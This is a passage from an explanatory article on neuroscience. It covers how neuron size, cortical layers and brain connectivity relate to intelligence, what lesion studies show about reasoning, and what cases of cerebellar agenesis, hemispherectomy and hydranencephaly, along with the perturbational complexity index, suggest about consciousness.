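| Total length of a neuron's dendrites | 25 | 0.51 |
| Number of dendritic branches | 25 | 0.46 |
| Spike speed, first spike | 31 | 0.41 |
| Spike speed during rapid firing | 31 | 0.46 |

Spike speed means how steeply the voltage rises at the start of a spike, not how fast the signal travels along an axon. Spikes become less steep when a neuron fires repeatedly. At 20 to 40 spikes per second, neurons from patients with IQs above 100 kept 84% of their initial speed, while those from the other patients kept 74%. Computer models of the cells suggest that this might matter for spike timing. In the models, neurons with long dendrites could time their spikes to follow signals that fluctuated 400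 to 500 times a second, while small neurons could follow only about 200 fluctuations a second.

The correlation of 0.51 between dendrite length and IQ is about twice as strong as the one for whole-brain volume, but it comes from 25 patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.75. The typical patient also contributed only two traced neurons out of billions. If half the variation in dendrite length between patients came from which cells were sampled, the true correlation would have to be about 0.72 to produce the observed 0.51. Dendrite length in one small patch of cortex would then account for half the variance in IQ. More likely, the true correlation is lower and chance inflated the observed one.

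Disease could also produce the correlation if severe epilepsy both stunted dendrites and lowered IQ. The 46 patients had an average IQ of 90, and 41 were taking anti-epileptic drugs, some of which can slow thinking. Goriounova's team reply that the tissue looked healthy and that neither IQ nor the cell measurements depended on the type of disease, how long it had lasted or how often seizures occurred. These checks are reassuring, but with 25 patients they would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about 70% of the time.

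### Thicker layers with sparser neurons

The same laboratory then studied which layers account for a thicker cortex. In *Expansion of cortical layers 2 and 3 in human left temporal cortex*, Heyer, Wilbers and colleagues examined tissue from 59 patients. In the left hemisphere, patients with higher verbal IQ had thicker second and third layers, where many neurons connect to other parts of the cortex. The correlation was 0.8 in 16 patients. The thickness of the deeper layers did not correlate with verbal IQ. The published version, *Verbal and General IQ Associate with Supragranular Layer Thickness and Cell Properties* (2021), reached the same conclusions.

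Heyer and colleagues measured neuron density in a separate group of 16 surgical patients. Where the second and third layers were thicker, neurons in the third layer were larger (correlation 0.54) and less densely packed (correlation −0.63), but their number was about the same. The team did not compare density with IQ in these patients, so the evidence that intelligent people have sparser neurons is indirect.

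If the finding holds up, it suggests that a thick cortex does not contain more neurons. The total number of cortical neurons depends on three measurements:

neurons = surface area × thickness × density

A cortex that is 10% thicker but 9% less dense has the same number of neurons under each square millimetre. If thickness and density generally offset each other in this way, people with more neurons would mostly have a larger cortical surface, and any benefit of a thicker cortex would come from having room for larger cells.

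This may also explain how long dendrites and low neurite density could both be associated with high scores. Suppose one person's neurons each have 20% more dendrite than another's but are packed 25% less densely. Each cubic millimetre then contains 10% less dendrite (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9), even though each neuron has more. Goriounova and colleagues suggest something similar, but the cells they studied came from the temporal lobe, while Genç's strongest results were mostly in frontal and parietal areas.

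The samples are too small to establish that the links are specific to the left temporal cortex, which is important for language, though Heyer and colleagues emphasise that they appeared only there. Dendrite length correlated with verbal IQ at 0.62 in 13 patients with left-sided tissue, but dendrites from the right came from only nine patients, too few for even a correlation of 0.62 to be statistically significant. It is also unclear whether the link is about language, because verbal IQ and full IQ correlated at 0.91 among these patients.

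The two Amsterdam studies may also share many patients. One traced 72 neurons and the other 71, each from 25 people. They should therefore count as little more than one study until another hospital repeats the work. Surgeons rarely remove healthy tissue from outside the temporal lobe, so even a much larger study would probably be mostly limited to that region.

### Regional density and good memory in old age

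Many scanning studies report that intelligent people have a higher "density" of grey matter in certain regions. This is an estimate of how much of each small cube in the scan is grey matter rather than white matter or fluid, not a measure of neuron density. A slight difference in the shape of a cortical fold can change the figure even if the number of neurons is the same.

Stereologists have found that neuron density differs between people. In the Danish sample, its standard deviation was 15 to 20% of the average in every lobe, though part of this must be counting error. The study compared neuron number with age, sex and body size, not test scores, so it can't show whether denser regions work better. Scans also don't show that size matters most in any one region. *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* found that the surface area of the whole cortex accounted for 2.7% of the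 variance in intelligence, and the best single region, the dorsolateral prefrontal area, accounted for 2.8%.

Walløe and colleagues report that neocortical neuron number falls by only 9.5% between the ages of 18 and 93, a little over half a standard deviation. Even if neuron number correlated with ability at 0.43, this loss would lower scores by about four IQ points. Performance on matrix puzzles usually falls much more, so most of the decline must have other causes, such as damaged connections or slower signals.

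In 2013 Carlos Humberto Andrade-Moraes and colleagues used the fractionator and found far fewer neurons in the cortex and hippocampus of people with Alzheimer's dementia than in those of healthy people. People who had the plaques and tangles of Alzheimer's disease but had shown no symptoms had not lost neurons in this way. This suggests that losing many neurons impairs thinking, but not that healthy people with more neurons than average think better.

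Tamar Gefen and colleagues study "SuperAgers", people over 80 whose memory is at least as good as that of people 20 to 30 years younger. In 2015 they examined the cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of each hemisphere, in five SuperAgers, in five people of similar age with average memory, and in five with memory problems. The groups did not differ in the total number or size of neurons there. SuperAgers had fewer tangles and a higher density of von Economo neurons, which are rare, large and spindle-shaped.

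In 2022 the same group reported that neurons in the second layer of the entorhinal cortex, which carries information to the hippocampus, were larger in SuperAgers, even compared with people 20 to 30 years younger. This resembles the Amsterdam finding that larger neurons go with higher scores. But Alzheimer's disease damages these cells early, so the SuperAgers may have escaped damage that had shrunk other people's neurons.

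## Connectivity and abstract reasoning in people

Brain scanners can map how the regions of a living person's brain connect. Over the past decade, researchers have used these maps to predict the test scores of people whose data weren't used to build the predictive model. The predictions are better than chance, but researchers disagree about what they reflect. Most of these studies predict general intelligence. A few predict performance on matrix puzzles or analogies, which test abstract reasoning more directly.

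### Two kinds of map

Structural connectivity refers to the bundles of axons that physically link brain regions. Software traces these bundles from diffusion MRI data by estimating which way water moves most freely at one point, taking a small step in that direction and repeating. The resulting path is called a streamline. Two regions with many streamlines between them are probably connected by a thick bundle, but a streamline is not an axon, and the number of streamlines depends partly on how the software works.

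Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, made such maps for 38,824 people from three British studies, mostly UK Biobank. They divided each brain into 85 regions, which makes 3,570 possible pairs, and kept the 818 connections that showed up consistently in all three studies. They described each connection in three ways:

- streamline count
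- fractional anisotropy, which is high if water strongly prefers one direction, as it does in orderly bundles
- mean diffusivity, which is high if water moves freely in general, often a sign of damaged tissue

Two brain regions are functionally connected when their activity rises and falls together. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, which increases in a region a few seconds after its neurons become more active. The person usually lies still with nothing to do, and the strength of a connection is the correlation between two regions' signals over the scan. Two regions can have a strong functional connection without any axons between them, for instance because a third region drives both. *Structural-functional brain network coupling during cognitive demand reveals intelligence-relevant communication strategies* (Popp, Thiele and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely maps of structural and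 functional connectivity match in 764 people and used that match to predict general intelligence.

### From a map to a predicted score

A typical functional map has 394 regions, so each person has 77,421 connection strengths. Researchers turn these into a predicted score as follows:

1. They divide the participants into a training group and a test group.
2. A computer compares the training group's connections with their scores and gives each connection a weight. The weight is usually positive if people with a stronger connection tend to score higher.
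3. For each person in the test group, the computer multiplies every connection strength by its weight and adds up the results.
4. The researchers correlate these predictions with the test group's actual scores.

predicted score = constant + (weight₁ × connection₁) + (weight₂ × connection₂) + …

If a study has few participants, researchers can use cross-validation, in which they hold out a different small group each time until everyone has been held out once.

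The model has to be tested on people it was not trained on. This is because there are far more connections than people, so the computer can always find weights that fit the training group. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, shuffled the scores so that each person had somebody else's. The model's predictions still had a correlation of about 0.5 with the shuffled scores of the people it had trained on, but the correlation averaged zero in other people.

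### How accurate the predictions are

In 2015 Emily Finn and colleagues predicted the scores of 118 young adults from the Human Connectome Project on matrix puzzles from their brain connectivity. They held out one person at a time, and the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.50. In 2018 Julien Dubois and colleagues studied 884 people from the same project, each with an hour of scanning, and combined several tests into a measure of general intelligence. They predicted 20% of the variance in this measure after controlling for age, sex and brain volume.

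Larger studies have found weaker links. In *Patterns of brain-wide associations reflect socioeconomics*, Marek (2026) used data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which follows almost 12,000 American children. Marek trained a model on about 2,300 nine- and ten-year-olds and used it to predict the scores of as many others. Buchanan's team tested their structural maps on 18,642 people from UK Biobank whose data had not been used to set the weights.

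| Year | Type of map | People | Correlation with real scores | Variance predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Functional | 118 young adults | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2018 | Functional | 884 young adults | about 0.45 | 20% |
| 2026 | Functional | 2,263 children | 0.36 | 13% |
| 2026 | Structural | 18,642 adults aged 45 to 83 | 0.26 | 7% |

Even a correlation of 0.45 is of little use for predicting one person's IQ, because it reduces the typical error only from 15 points to 13.4.

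Some of the decline in the table comes from noisier data. The children had 20 minutes of scanning and the young adults had 60, and UK Biobank uses short, unsupervised touchscreen tests.

The structural result of 0.26 came from streamline counts, and much of it may reflect brain size. Bigger brains produce more streamlines, with a correlation of 0.80. Brain volume correlates with general intelligence at 0.28 in UK Biobank, so a map of 818 connections predicted scores about as well as a single measurement of size. Fractional anisotropy and mean diffusivity give better evidence that the wiring itself matters, because they are almost unrelated to brain size. They predicted scores with correlations between 0.13 and 0.18, or 2 to 3% of the variance.

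### How many people a study needs

For years, most scanning studies were far too small to find links of this size. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) used data from about 50,000 people to estimate how large the links between brains and behaviour are. They correlated single brain measurements, such as one connection or the thickness of one patch of cortex, with 41 measures that included test scores and psychiatric symptoms. The typical correlation was 0.01, and the largest that replicated in a second sample was 0.16.

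A typical imaging study has about 25 participants. In a sample that small, chance can shift a correlation by 0.5 in either direction, so two teams could study the same connection and reach opposite conclusions. Even when Marek and colleagues compared two groups of 1,964 children, only 25% of the links with single brain measurements replicated.

Better scans would help, but only up to a point. A child's functional connections correlated at only 0.48 from one measurement to another, while the cognitive tests had a reliability of 0.90. With perfect measurements, the largest correlation would become

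0.16 ÷ √(0.48 × 0.90) ≈ 0.24

Spisak and colleagues objected that models combining many connections need far fewer people. Using data from the Human Connectome Project and a different statistical method, they found that 75 to 500 participants were enough for replicable predictions of five of the six measures they tried. General cognitive ability was among the easiest to predict.

In a reply to that criticism, Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) ran the same code on the ABCD children. With 1,000 children for training, 31% of the predictions replicated, compared with 14% with 500 children and none with 75. Predictions of cognitive ability were about 40% less accurate than in the Human Connectome Project, whose participants are more alike and were all scanned on the same machine.

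The two sides disagree less about intelligence than about scanning research in general. Many of the failures in the ABCD data involved mental health, which is harder to predict. Predictions of cognitive ability replicated with 200 children for training and 200 for testing. A few hundred people are therefore enough to show that connectivity predicts intelligence at all, but identifying which connections are responsible takes thousands. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025) found in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* that scanning each person for longer can partly make up for having fewer people.

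### Movement, age and neighbourhood

A large sample doesn't rule out other explanations. Head movement is the best-known problem in functional scans, because moving by a millimetre changes the signal in many regions and creates false correlations. If restless children also score lower, a computer could predict scores from their movement. In 2022 Marek and colleagues kept only children with at least eight minutes of nearly motionless data, which left 3,928. Looser rules kept 9,753 children and produced links of similar size, so movement probably doesn't explain most of the links. Strict rules have a drawback, since children who can lie still for eight minutes may not be typical.

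Age matters more in adults because white matter deteriorates and test scores fall as people get older. A sample of mixed ages would therefore show a correlation even if wiring made no difference among people of the same age. Buchanan and colleagues adjusted for age, but the links between water movement and test scores were still stronger in older participants, especially in frontal regions. In older people, the scans may partly measure how much the brain has deteriorated.

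Education could also affect both scores and brains. Buchanan's team adjusted for age, sex and scanner but not for education, and people with more education had higher scores in all three samples.

The most serious challenge comes from the 2026 study of children. It compared brain connectivity with 649 features of the children and their lives, and neighbourhood social and economic conditions had the strongest link. The connections linked to IQ were largely the same as those linked to living in a better-off area. They were concentrated in regions for movement and sensation, not in those people use to reason, and they resembled the pattern linked to sleep and stimulant drugs.

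Adjusting for neighbourhood reduced the correlation between predicted and actual IQ from 0.36 to 0.23. The researchers then trained models on samples of 579 children. When the sample covered the whole range of neighbourhoods, the correlation in new children was 0.30, but when it included only children from better-off areas, the correlation was 0.01. Models trained to predict IQ were even better at predicting neighbourhood. Marek concludes that the models had learned patterns related to social background, which correlates with IQ.

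This is strong evidence that the usual figures for children are inflated, but adjusting for neighbourhood could also remove a real effect. If children in poor areas sleep badly, and bad sleep alters their connectivity in a way that makes them reason less well, then connectivity is part of the cause and the adjustment would hide it. Alternatively, the scans may only show which children were drowsy in the scanner that day.

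A twin study suggests that social background isn't the whole explanation in adults. *Genetic contribution to intrinsic functional connectivity underlying general intelligence* reports that a model trained on one twin from each pair predicted the other twin's score for identical twins but not for fraternal twins. Fraternal twins also grow up in the same home, so a model that relied only on family background should have worked for them too. The result points to genes, although finding a significant result in one group but not the other is weak evidence that the groups differ.

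### The parieto-frontal account

In 2007 Rex Jung and Richard Haier reviewed 37 imaging studies and proposed that intelligence depends mainly on a network linking the parietal lobes, at the upper back of the brain, with the frontal lobes. They called this the parieto-frontal integration theory. Applied to a matrix puzzle, it works roughly like this:

1. Visual areas and parts of the temporal lobes identify the shapes.
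2. The parietal cortex works out how the shapes relate to one another, for example that each row gains a line.
3. The frontal cortex tests possible rules against the rest of the grid.
4. The anterior cingulate, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, helps to select one answer and suppress the others.

Bundles of axons have to carry information quickly and accurately between these areas, so the theory is about connections as much as regions.

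Finn's results fitted well, because connections involving frontal and parietal regions were the best predictors. But Dubois and colleagues found that leaving out any one network made little difference to their predictions, because the relevant information was spread across the brain and much of it was redundant.

Buchanan and colleagues also found that streamline measures were related to intelligence in 72 of the 85 regions, including the insula, the thalamus and the hippocampus, which the original theory left out or played down. Connections between lobes were involved more often than connections within a lobe, as the theory would predict.

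The links found "almost everywhere" can still be weak, because in a sample of 20,000 people even a correlation of 0.02 is statistically significant. The average link for a single connection was only 0.03 to 0.05. Nearly all the parietal regions had relatively strong links, so the theory may include some of the most important areas but too few of the others that contribute.

How widely a brain region's connections are spread may matter more for intelligence than how many it has. *Decoding the human brain during intelligence testing* found that intelligence was unrelated to the total connectedness of brain regions. However, in people with higher scores, the connections of four frontal and parietal regions were spread more widely across different brain systems.

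### Global efficiency

A simpler idea is that intelligent people have brains in which information can travel between any two regions in few steps. Network scientists measure this as global efficiency, which is the average of 1 ÷ d over all pairs of regions, where d is the length of the shortest path between the two.

Take four regions in a chain, A–B–C–D. Three pairs are one step apart, two pairs (A–C and B–D) are two steps apart, and A–D is three steps apart:

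(1 + 1 + 1 + ½ + ½ + ⅓) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.72

Rearranging the same three links so that A connects directly to each of the others raises the efficiency to 0.75, because no pair is more than two steps apart. Adding a fourth link to the original chain, joining its ends to make a ring, gives 0.83. If every region had a direct link to every other, the efficiency would be 1.

In 2009 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues reported that people with higher IQs had shorter paths in their functional networks, and so higher global efficiency. The finding became well known, but the study had only 19 participants, too few for any correlation below about 0.46 to be statistically significant.

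In 2018 Johann Kruschwitz and colleagues found no such link in 1,096 people from the Human Connectome Project. A study of that size would detect a true correlation of 0.1 about nine times out of ten. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* also found no link between general intelligence and global efficiency in four datasets with more than 2,000 people in total.

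The largest test so far, by Fiona Molloy, Chandra Sripada and colleagues, used 5,937 children and 847 adults. Petrova (2026) reports in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study* that none of the team's nine whole-brain measures was meaningfully related to intelligence. Measures of how individual regions connect did predict it, and together they captured 36 to 39% of the predictive power of the full map. The best of these measures was how strongly a region connects with others in its own network. Higher values went with higher intelligence in some regions, such as parts of the cerebellum, and with lower intelligence in others, such as the striatum. An average over the whole brain would cancel out these opposite effects.

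*The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026) reports that intelligence depends on weak, long-range connections and on a small-world layout, one of the whole-brain properties that Molloy's team had found to be unrelated to intelligence. Both studies used adults from the Human Connectome Project, so the choice of participants is unlikely to explain the conflict. However, the 2026 study modelled structural and functional maps together, while Molloy's team used only functional scans of people at rest. For functional networks at rest, Molloy's null result is more convincing because it also held in thousands of children.

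Another reason to doubt functional efficiency is that a path through a functional network is a chain of correlations, and there may be no axons along it for a signal to follow. The idea of efficiency should suit structural networks better. *Brain Anatomical Network and Intelligence* reported in 2009 that people with higher IQs had more efficient structural networks, and Buchanan and colleagues found the same in their much larger sample.

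Brain size complicates this too, because a larger brain can seem more efficient without any difference in layout. In a network weighted by streamline counts, doubling every count halves the length of every path and doubles the efficiency, unless researchers rescale the counts. Buchanan's team also found links in networks weighted by fractional anisotropy, which brain size hardly affects, but in UK Biobank these links were below 0.1.

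### Evidence from brain damage

A correlation can't show that a connection or region is necessary for reasoning. A region may be active during a puzzle because the person is making an effort or moving their eyes. If damage to the region makes people worse at reasoning but leaves their other abilities intact, the region, or the fibres running through it, probably contributes to reasoning.

Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, studied 247 patients with damage on one side of the brain, mostly from tumours or strokes. In the analogy test, patients saw sets of coloured numbers and chose which of two other sets followed the same abstract rule. If the numbers in one set got steadily larger, for example, the match might be a set whose colours got steadily darker. In a control task, patients only had to choose the set that looked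 most similar.

In the deduction test, the patient read short verbal problems and had to say whether a conclusion followed. In some problems it did. For example, if Samantha is braver than Rebecca but less brave than Lucy, Lucy must be braver than Rebecca. In others, the information given was not enough to decide. If Chris gets better grades than both Helen and Dorothy, nobody can tell which of those two does better. The table gives average scores, and guessing would produce about 50% in every column.

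| Group | Matching by appearance | Analogies | Deductions with no definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 99% | 79% | 76% |
| Damage towards the back of the brain | 98% | 77% | 71% |
| Left frontal damage | 97% | 73% | 66% |
| Right frontal damage | 96% | 63% | 48% |

Patients with right frontal damage had no trouble seeing and comparing the sets, but they were much worse at analogies and no better than chance at the indefinite deductions. They also did worse than patients with left frontal damage on Raven's matrices. A statistical map of the damage linked all three reasoning tests to overlapping areas of the right frontal lobe. Mole and colleagues suggest that these areas help people keep several unfamiliar relations in mind at once.

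Patients with left frontal damage did worse than the right frontal patients on two other tests: listing words that begin with S, and naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The right frontal patients were therefore not simply more impaired in general. The deduction test was entirely verbal, so their problem was not limited to pictures or spatial patterns either.

These results conflict with many imaging studies. *Deductive‐reasoning brain networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) combined 38 articles and found that deduction mainly activated areas on the left, including part of the parietal lobe. The left side may be active because people silently put the problem into words, which may help but not be essential. The two kinds of study also used different problems, and left frontal areas may matter more for deductions from statements such as "all As are Bs".

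The lack of impairment after damage to the back of the brain is evidence against the parieto-frontal account, but it doesn't refute it. All the patients had damage on one side only. If either parietal lobe can support abstract reasoning alone, losing one would have little effect, even though losing both might cause severe impairment. The brain can also reorganise around a slow-growing tumour.

Earlier lesion studies did implicate the parietal lobes. In 2010 Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues studied 80 patients and found that damage to particular frontal and parietal areas predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. That year Jan Gläscher and colleagues linked general intelligence in 241 patients to frontal and parietal areas and the fibres between them. These areas were mostly on the left, perhaps because Gläscher's tests relied more on language. There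 is therefore strong evidence that reasoning needs the frontal lobes, but the role of the parietal lobes is unsettled.

Lesion studies also can't show why one healthy person reasons better than another. People must be able to see a printed matrix puzzle to solve it, but differences in eyesight explain little of the variation in scores among those who can. Similarly, a right frontal network could be essential to reasoning and still differ too little between healthy people to affect their scores.

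Mole and colleagues found no significant correlation between the volume of a patient's lesion and performance on any of the three reasoning tests. Larger lesions generally destroy more neurons, so in these patients, where neurons were lost seems to have mattered more than how many. The comparison may miss the worst cases, because people with very extensive damage are often too ill to take such tests.

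## Awareness in damaged, sleeping and anaesthetised brains

A person who falls into dreamless sleep or is anaesthetised with propofol stops having experiences within minutes. The number and density of their neurons stay the same, and their axons and synapses barely change in that time. Neuron number, density and anatomical connectivity therefore can't be sufficient for awareness. *Neuropsychology of Consciousness* attributes the loss to a change in how the nervous system as a whole is organised, whether the cause is sleep, a drug or a coma.

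This argument assumes that people really do lose awareness. People woken from deep sleep often report nothing, but they might have had an experience and forgotten it. A few surgical patients are aware during their operations. Still, it would be strange if everyone had rich experiences during every operation and forgot nearly all of them.

The number of neurons might still determine how much a brain can experience while it is awake. Sleep can't test this idea, but brain damage provides a better test because some people are awake with far fewer neurons than usual.

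### Living without a cerebellum

The cerebellum holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and a few people are born without one. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) describes a 24-year-old woman who went to hospital with dizziness, a month of nausea and more than 20 years of unsteady walking. Scans showed no cerebellar tissue. If the rest of her brain was typical, she had about 17 billion neurons, a fifth of the usual number.

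Her mother said that she first stood unaided at four and walked unaided at seven, and that she never ran or jumped. Nobody could understand her speech until she was six, and she did not go to school. As an adult she was married with a daughter, and her doctors described her motor problems as moderate and her mental impairment as mild. She was clearly aware, since she had come to hospital to complain of how she felt.

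Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, warn against the "neuromyth" that people without a cerebellum function normally. In every well-studied case, the person had both motor problems, such as late walking or slurred speech, and cognitive problems, such as delayed language or poor results at school. The missing neurons matter for cognitive ability, but people can be aware without them.

*Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria* notes that data on living patients with cerebellar agenesis are scarce and inconsistent, and that most of these patients have small remnants of the cerebellum. When a brain develops without a cerebellum, other regions may also take over some of the cerebellum's functions. Such compensation is less likely to explain why people who lose cerebellar tissue later in life remain conscious. Giulio Tononi concluded from such cases, in *An information integration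 theory of consciousness* (2004), that the cerebellum's direct contribution to experience is minimal.

The usual explanation is the cerebellum's wiring. In the cortex, most neurons excite other neurons, many of which send signals back, so activity can spread between distant areas and sustain itself. The output cells of the cerebellar cortex, the Purkinje cells, inhibit their targets instead. *Specific mechanisms linking network information processing to the generation of qualia* points out that feedback within the cerebellum is also inhibitory, so its circuits can't keep a response going after the input stops. Tononi adds that patches of the cerebellum tend to work independently, with little interaction between distant ones. Several theories of consciousness rely on this difference between the cortex and the cerebellum.

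People can clearly be conscious without a cerebellum, but not everyone accepts that it is irrelevant, and it may add something to normal experience. Coppola (2023), in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, points out that imaging studies repeatedly find differences in the cerebellum between conscious and unconscious people, but that researchers rarely discuss them. *The complexity of the stream of consciousness* reports similar differences. Magnetic stimulation of the cerebellum can also affect how accurately people perceive things. But the cerebellum exchanges signals with the cortex, so its activity should change when the cortex changes, even if it plays no part in producing awareness.

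### Losing half the cortex

In 1954 the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper summarised 750 epilepsy operations. They used only local anaesthetic, so they could talk with their patients while removing large pieces of cortex. Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, reports that these removals never interrupted a patient's consciousness. Penfield and Jasper found that removing an entire hemisphere (hemispherectomy) deprived people of particular abilities and kinds of information, but not of consciousness.

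Surgeons usually perform hemispherectomies on children, whose brains adapt well, but adults can also recover. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, studied a high-functioning middle-aged man six years after a functional hemispherectomy that followed a massive stroke. They scanned his brain at rest and found that the networks in his remaining hemisphere had stronger functional connections with one another than those of 20 healthy people. The stronger connections may be how his brain compensated, but a scan of one patient can't establish that.

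A person with one working hemisphere uses about eight billion cortical neurons, half the usual number. If awareness were proportional to that number, such people would be half as aware as everyone else. They often lose sight on one side, so their experience loses some of its content. But no existing test can show whether the remaining experience is fainter, and the patients can describe it much as other people describe theirs.

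Surgeons now often leave the diseased hemisphere in place and cut its connections, an operation called hemispherotomy. The isolated cortex keeps its blood supply, so its neurons stay alive, but it can no longer exchange signals with the rest of the brain. Any experience it supports therefore could not be reported. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* reports that this cortex produces slow electrical waves like those of deep sleep while the patient is awake. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, concluded that the isolated side is less conscious.

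However, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) found in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* that the isolated hemisphere keeps a pattern of activity typical of people at rest. This is weak evidence of awareness, because anaesthetised monkeys show a similar pattern. The hemisphere is probably unaware, although it may contain billions of neurons.

### A brain pressed against the skull

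In 2007 Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described in *The Lancet* a 44-year-old French civil servant, married with two children, whose skull was mostly full of fluid. He had gone to hospital with mild weakness in his left leg. As a baby he had hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain's cavities. Doctors inserted a shunt to drain the fluid and removed it when he was 14.

AFP's *Tiny brain, normal life* (2007) quotes Feuillet as saying that the brain was "virtually absent", but also that its tissue was "completely crushed" against the skull. Crushed tissue, unlike absent tissue, may still have most of its neurons. If the same neurons fit into half the space, their density doubles. Nobody counted the neurons, and Feuillet told New Scientist that his team had not measured the brain's volume either. He judged by eye that it was reduced by more than 50 to 75%.

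The man's life was ordinary, but his IQ was 75, lower than that of about 95% of people. Rex Jung, who helped develop the parieto-frontal theory of intelligence, comments in *“Is Your Brain Really Necessary?”, Revisited* (2015) that the brain can adapt when damage happens very slowly. He adds that detailed testing of such patients would reveal deficits. He also says their intelligence must have fallen far below its original level, but this is hard to check when the disease began in infancy.

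The case shows that a brain can work in a very unusual shape. People often cite it as evidence that a person can manage with very little brain, but without a neuron count it is weak evidence of how many neurons a person needs for intelligence or awareness.

### Children born with almost no cortex

In hydranencephaly, a different condition, most of the cortex really is missing because a stroke or another injury destroyed it before birth. Fluid fills the space. *Hydranencephaly in Neonate With Prenatal Exposure to Alcohol During Pregnancy* reports that the thalamus, brainstem and cerebellum typically survive, sometimes along with part of the visual cortex. Doctors have routinely classed these children as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware.

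Bjorn Merker disagreed after getting to know some of them. He joined an internet group for their parents and carers, read more than 26,000 messages and saved about 1,200 that contained useful observations. In 2004 he spent a week with five of the families on a joint trip to Disney World and filmed four hours of video. The children were between ten months and five years old.

They smiled and laughed during play, and arched their backs and cried when something upset them. They responded differently to familiar people and preferred particular toys or tunes. Some kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or used switches to turn on toys. Merker's account agrees with Alan Shewmon and colleagues, who assessed four such children in 1999 and judged them all conscious by the ordinary criteria of a neurological examination.

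Merker infers that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness without the cortex. The children's abilities don't fit the pattern expected if remnants of cortex were responsible. The children usually hear better than they see, even though visual cortex survives more often than auditory cortex. Merker also cites a girl described in 1926 who smiled normally, although an autopsy found no neural tissue above the thalamus.

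The objection that these behaviours may not involve experience is harder to answer. In a commentary published with Merker's paper, Ralf-Peter Behrendt argues that the behaviours could be automatic patterns set off by suitable stimuli, and mentions blindsight as evidence that people can respond to things they don't consciously see. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, accepts that the brainstem is crucial for wakefulness but distinguishes it from subjective experience.

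Merker gives particular weight to the children's absence seizures, brief lapses in which they stop responding. Parents easily notice when a child is "back". But a seizure that interrupted automatic reactions would look the same from outside, so this doesn't answer Behrendt. Parents may also read feelings into reflexes, and the children Merker met may not be typical, since they had survived long enough and were well enough to travel.

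Massive damage to the cortex on both sides typically leaves adults in a vegetative state, which seems to suggest that awareness depends on the cortex. Merker replies that this damage also disrupts parts of the brainstem that normally receive signals from the cortex. Coppola adds that most reported cases of complete cortical destruction have metabolic or toxic causes, which may harm deeper structures as well. A brainstem that develops without a cortex might also depend less on one.

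The behaviour of these children is good evidence that they can learn and have preferences, and weaker evidence that they feel anything. Merker reports that some medical staff are surprised when parents ask for pain relief for a crying child during an invasive procedure. Even a moderate chance that the child feels pain is a good reason to provide pain relief.

Neuron counts don't help determine who is aware in these cases. If the cerebellum develops normally, a child with hydranencephaly could have about four times as many neurons as the woman without a cerebellum. Researchers dispute whether such a child is aware, but nobody doubts that the woman is.

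### The perturbational complexity index

Most of these disputes arise because doctors judge awareness from behaviour. A person who is paralysed or can't understand instructions may be fully aware but show no sign of it. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced a measure that requires no response from the person. They called it the perturbational complexity index (PCI), and they calculate it as follows:

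1. A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which makes neurons in the cortex underneath fire. The team repeats this about 200 times.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response, and the team averages the recordings to reduce noise.
3. A computer estimates which parts of the cortex produced the signals during the first 300 milliseconds.
4. It makes a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment, and enters 1 if the activity was significantly above the background level and 0 if it was not.
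5. It measures how far the table can be compressed. The fewer repeated patterns there are, the less it compresses and the higher the score.

The compression method is easiest to follow with a single row of digits. The computer reads from left to right and divides the row into pieces, each of which is the shortest stretch that has not already occurred. (The last piece may be a repeat, because the row runs out.)

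| Row of digits | Pieces | Number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0000000000000000 | 0, then the rest | 2 |
| 0101010101010101 | 0, 1, then the rest | 3 |
| 0001101001000101 | 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000, 101 | 6 |

A table with very few 1s compresses well whatever their arrangement, so the index corrects for the proportion of 1s:

PCI = (number of pieces × log₂ L) ÷ (L × H)

Here L is the number of entries in the table and H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), where p is the proportion of 1s. For a large table, a random pattern scores about 1 and a completely regular one scores close to 0.

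The index can be low because the response to a pulse is local or because it is uniform. In one volunteer, a pulse during deep sleep produced only a brief response near the coil, and the index was 0.21. A stronger pulse activated much of the cortex, but all the areas responded in much the same way, so the index rose only to 0.23. When the volunteer was awake, the weaker pulse set off varied activity in many areas, and the index was 0.51.

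Casali and colleagues tested 32 healthy people and 20 patients with brain injuries. Patients in a minimally conscious state show slight or inconsistent signs of awareness, while those with locked-in syndrome are aware but almost completely paralysed.

| State | Range of the index |
|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 0.44–0.67 |
| Locked-in syndrome (2 patients) | 0.51–0.62 |
| Recovered from a minimally conscious state (6 patients) | 0.37–0.52 |
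| Minimally conscious state (6 patients) | 0.32–0.49 |
| Light sedation with propofol | 0.34–0.42 |
| Deep sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Anaesthesia or deep sedation | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state (6 patients) | 0.19–0.31 |

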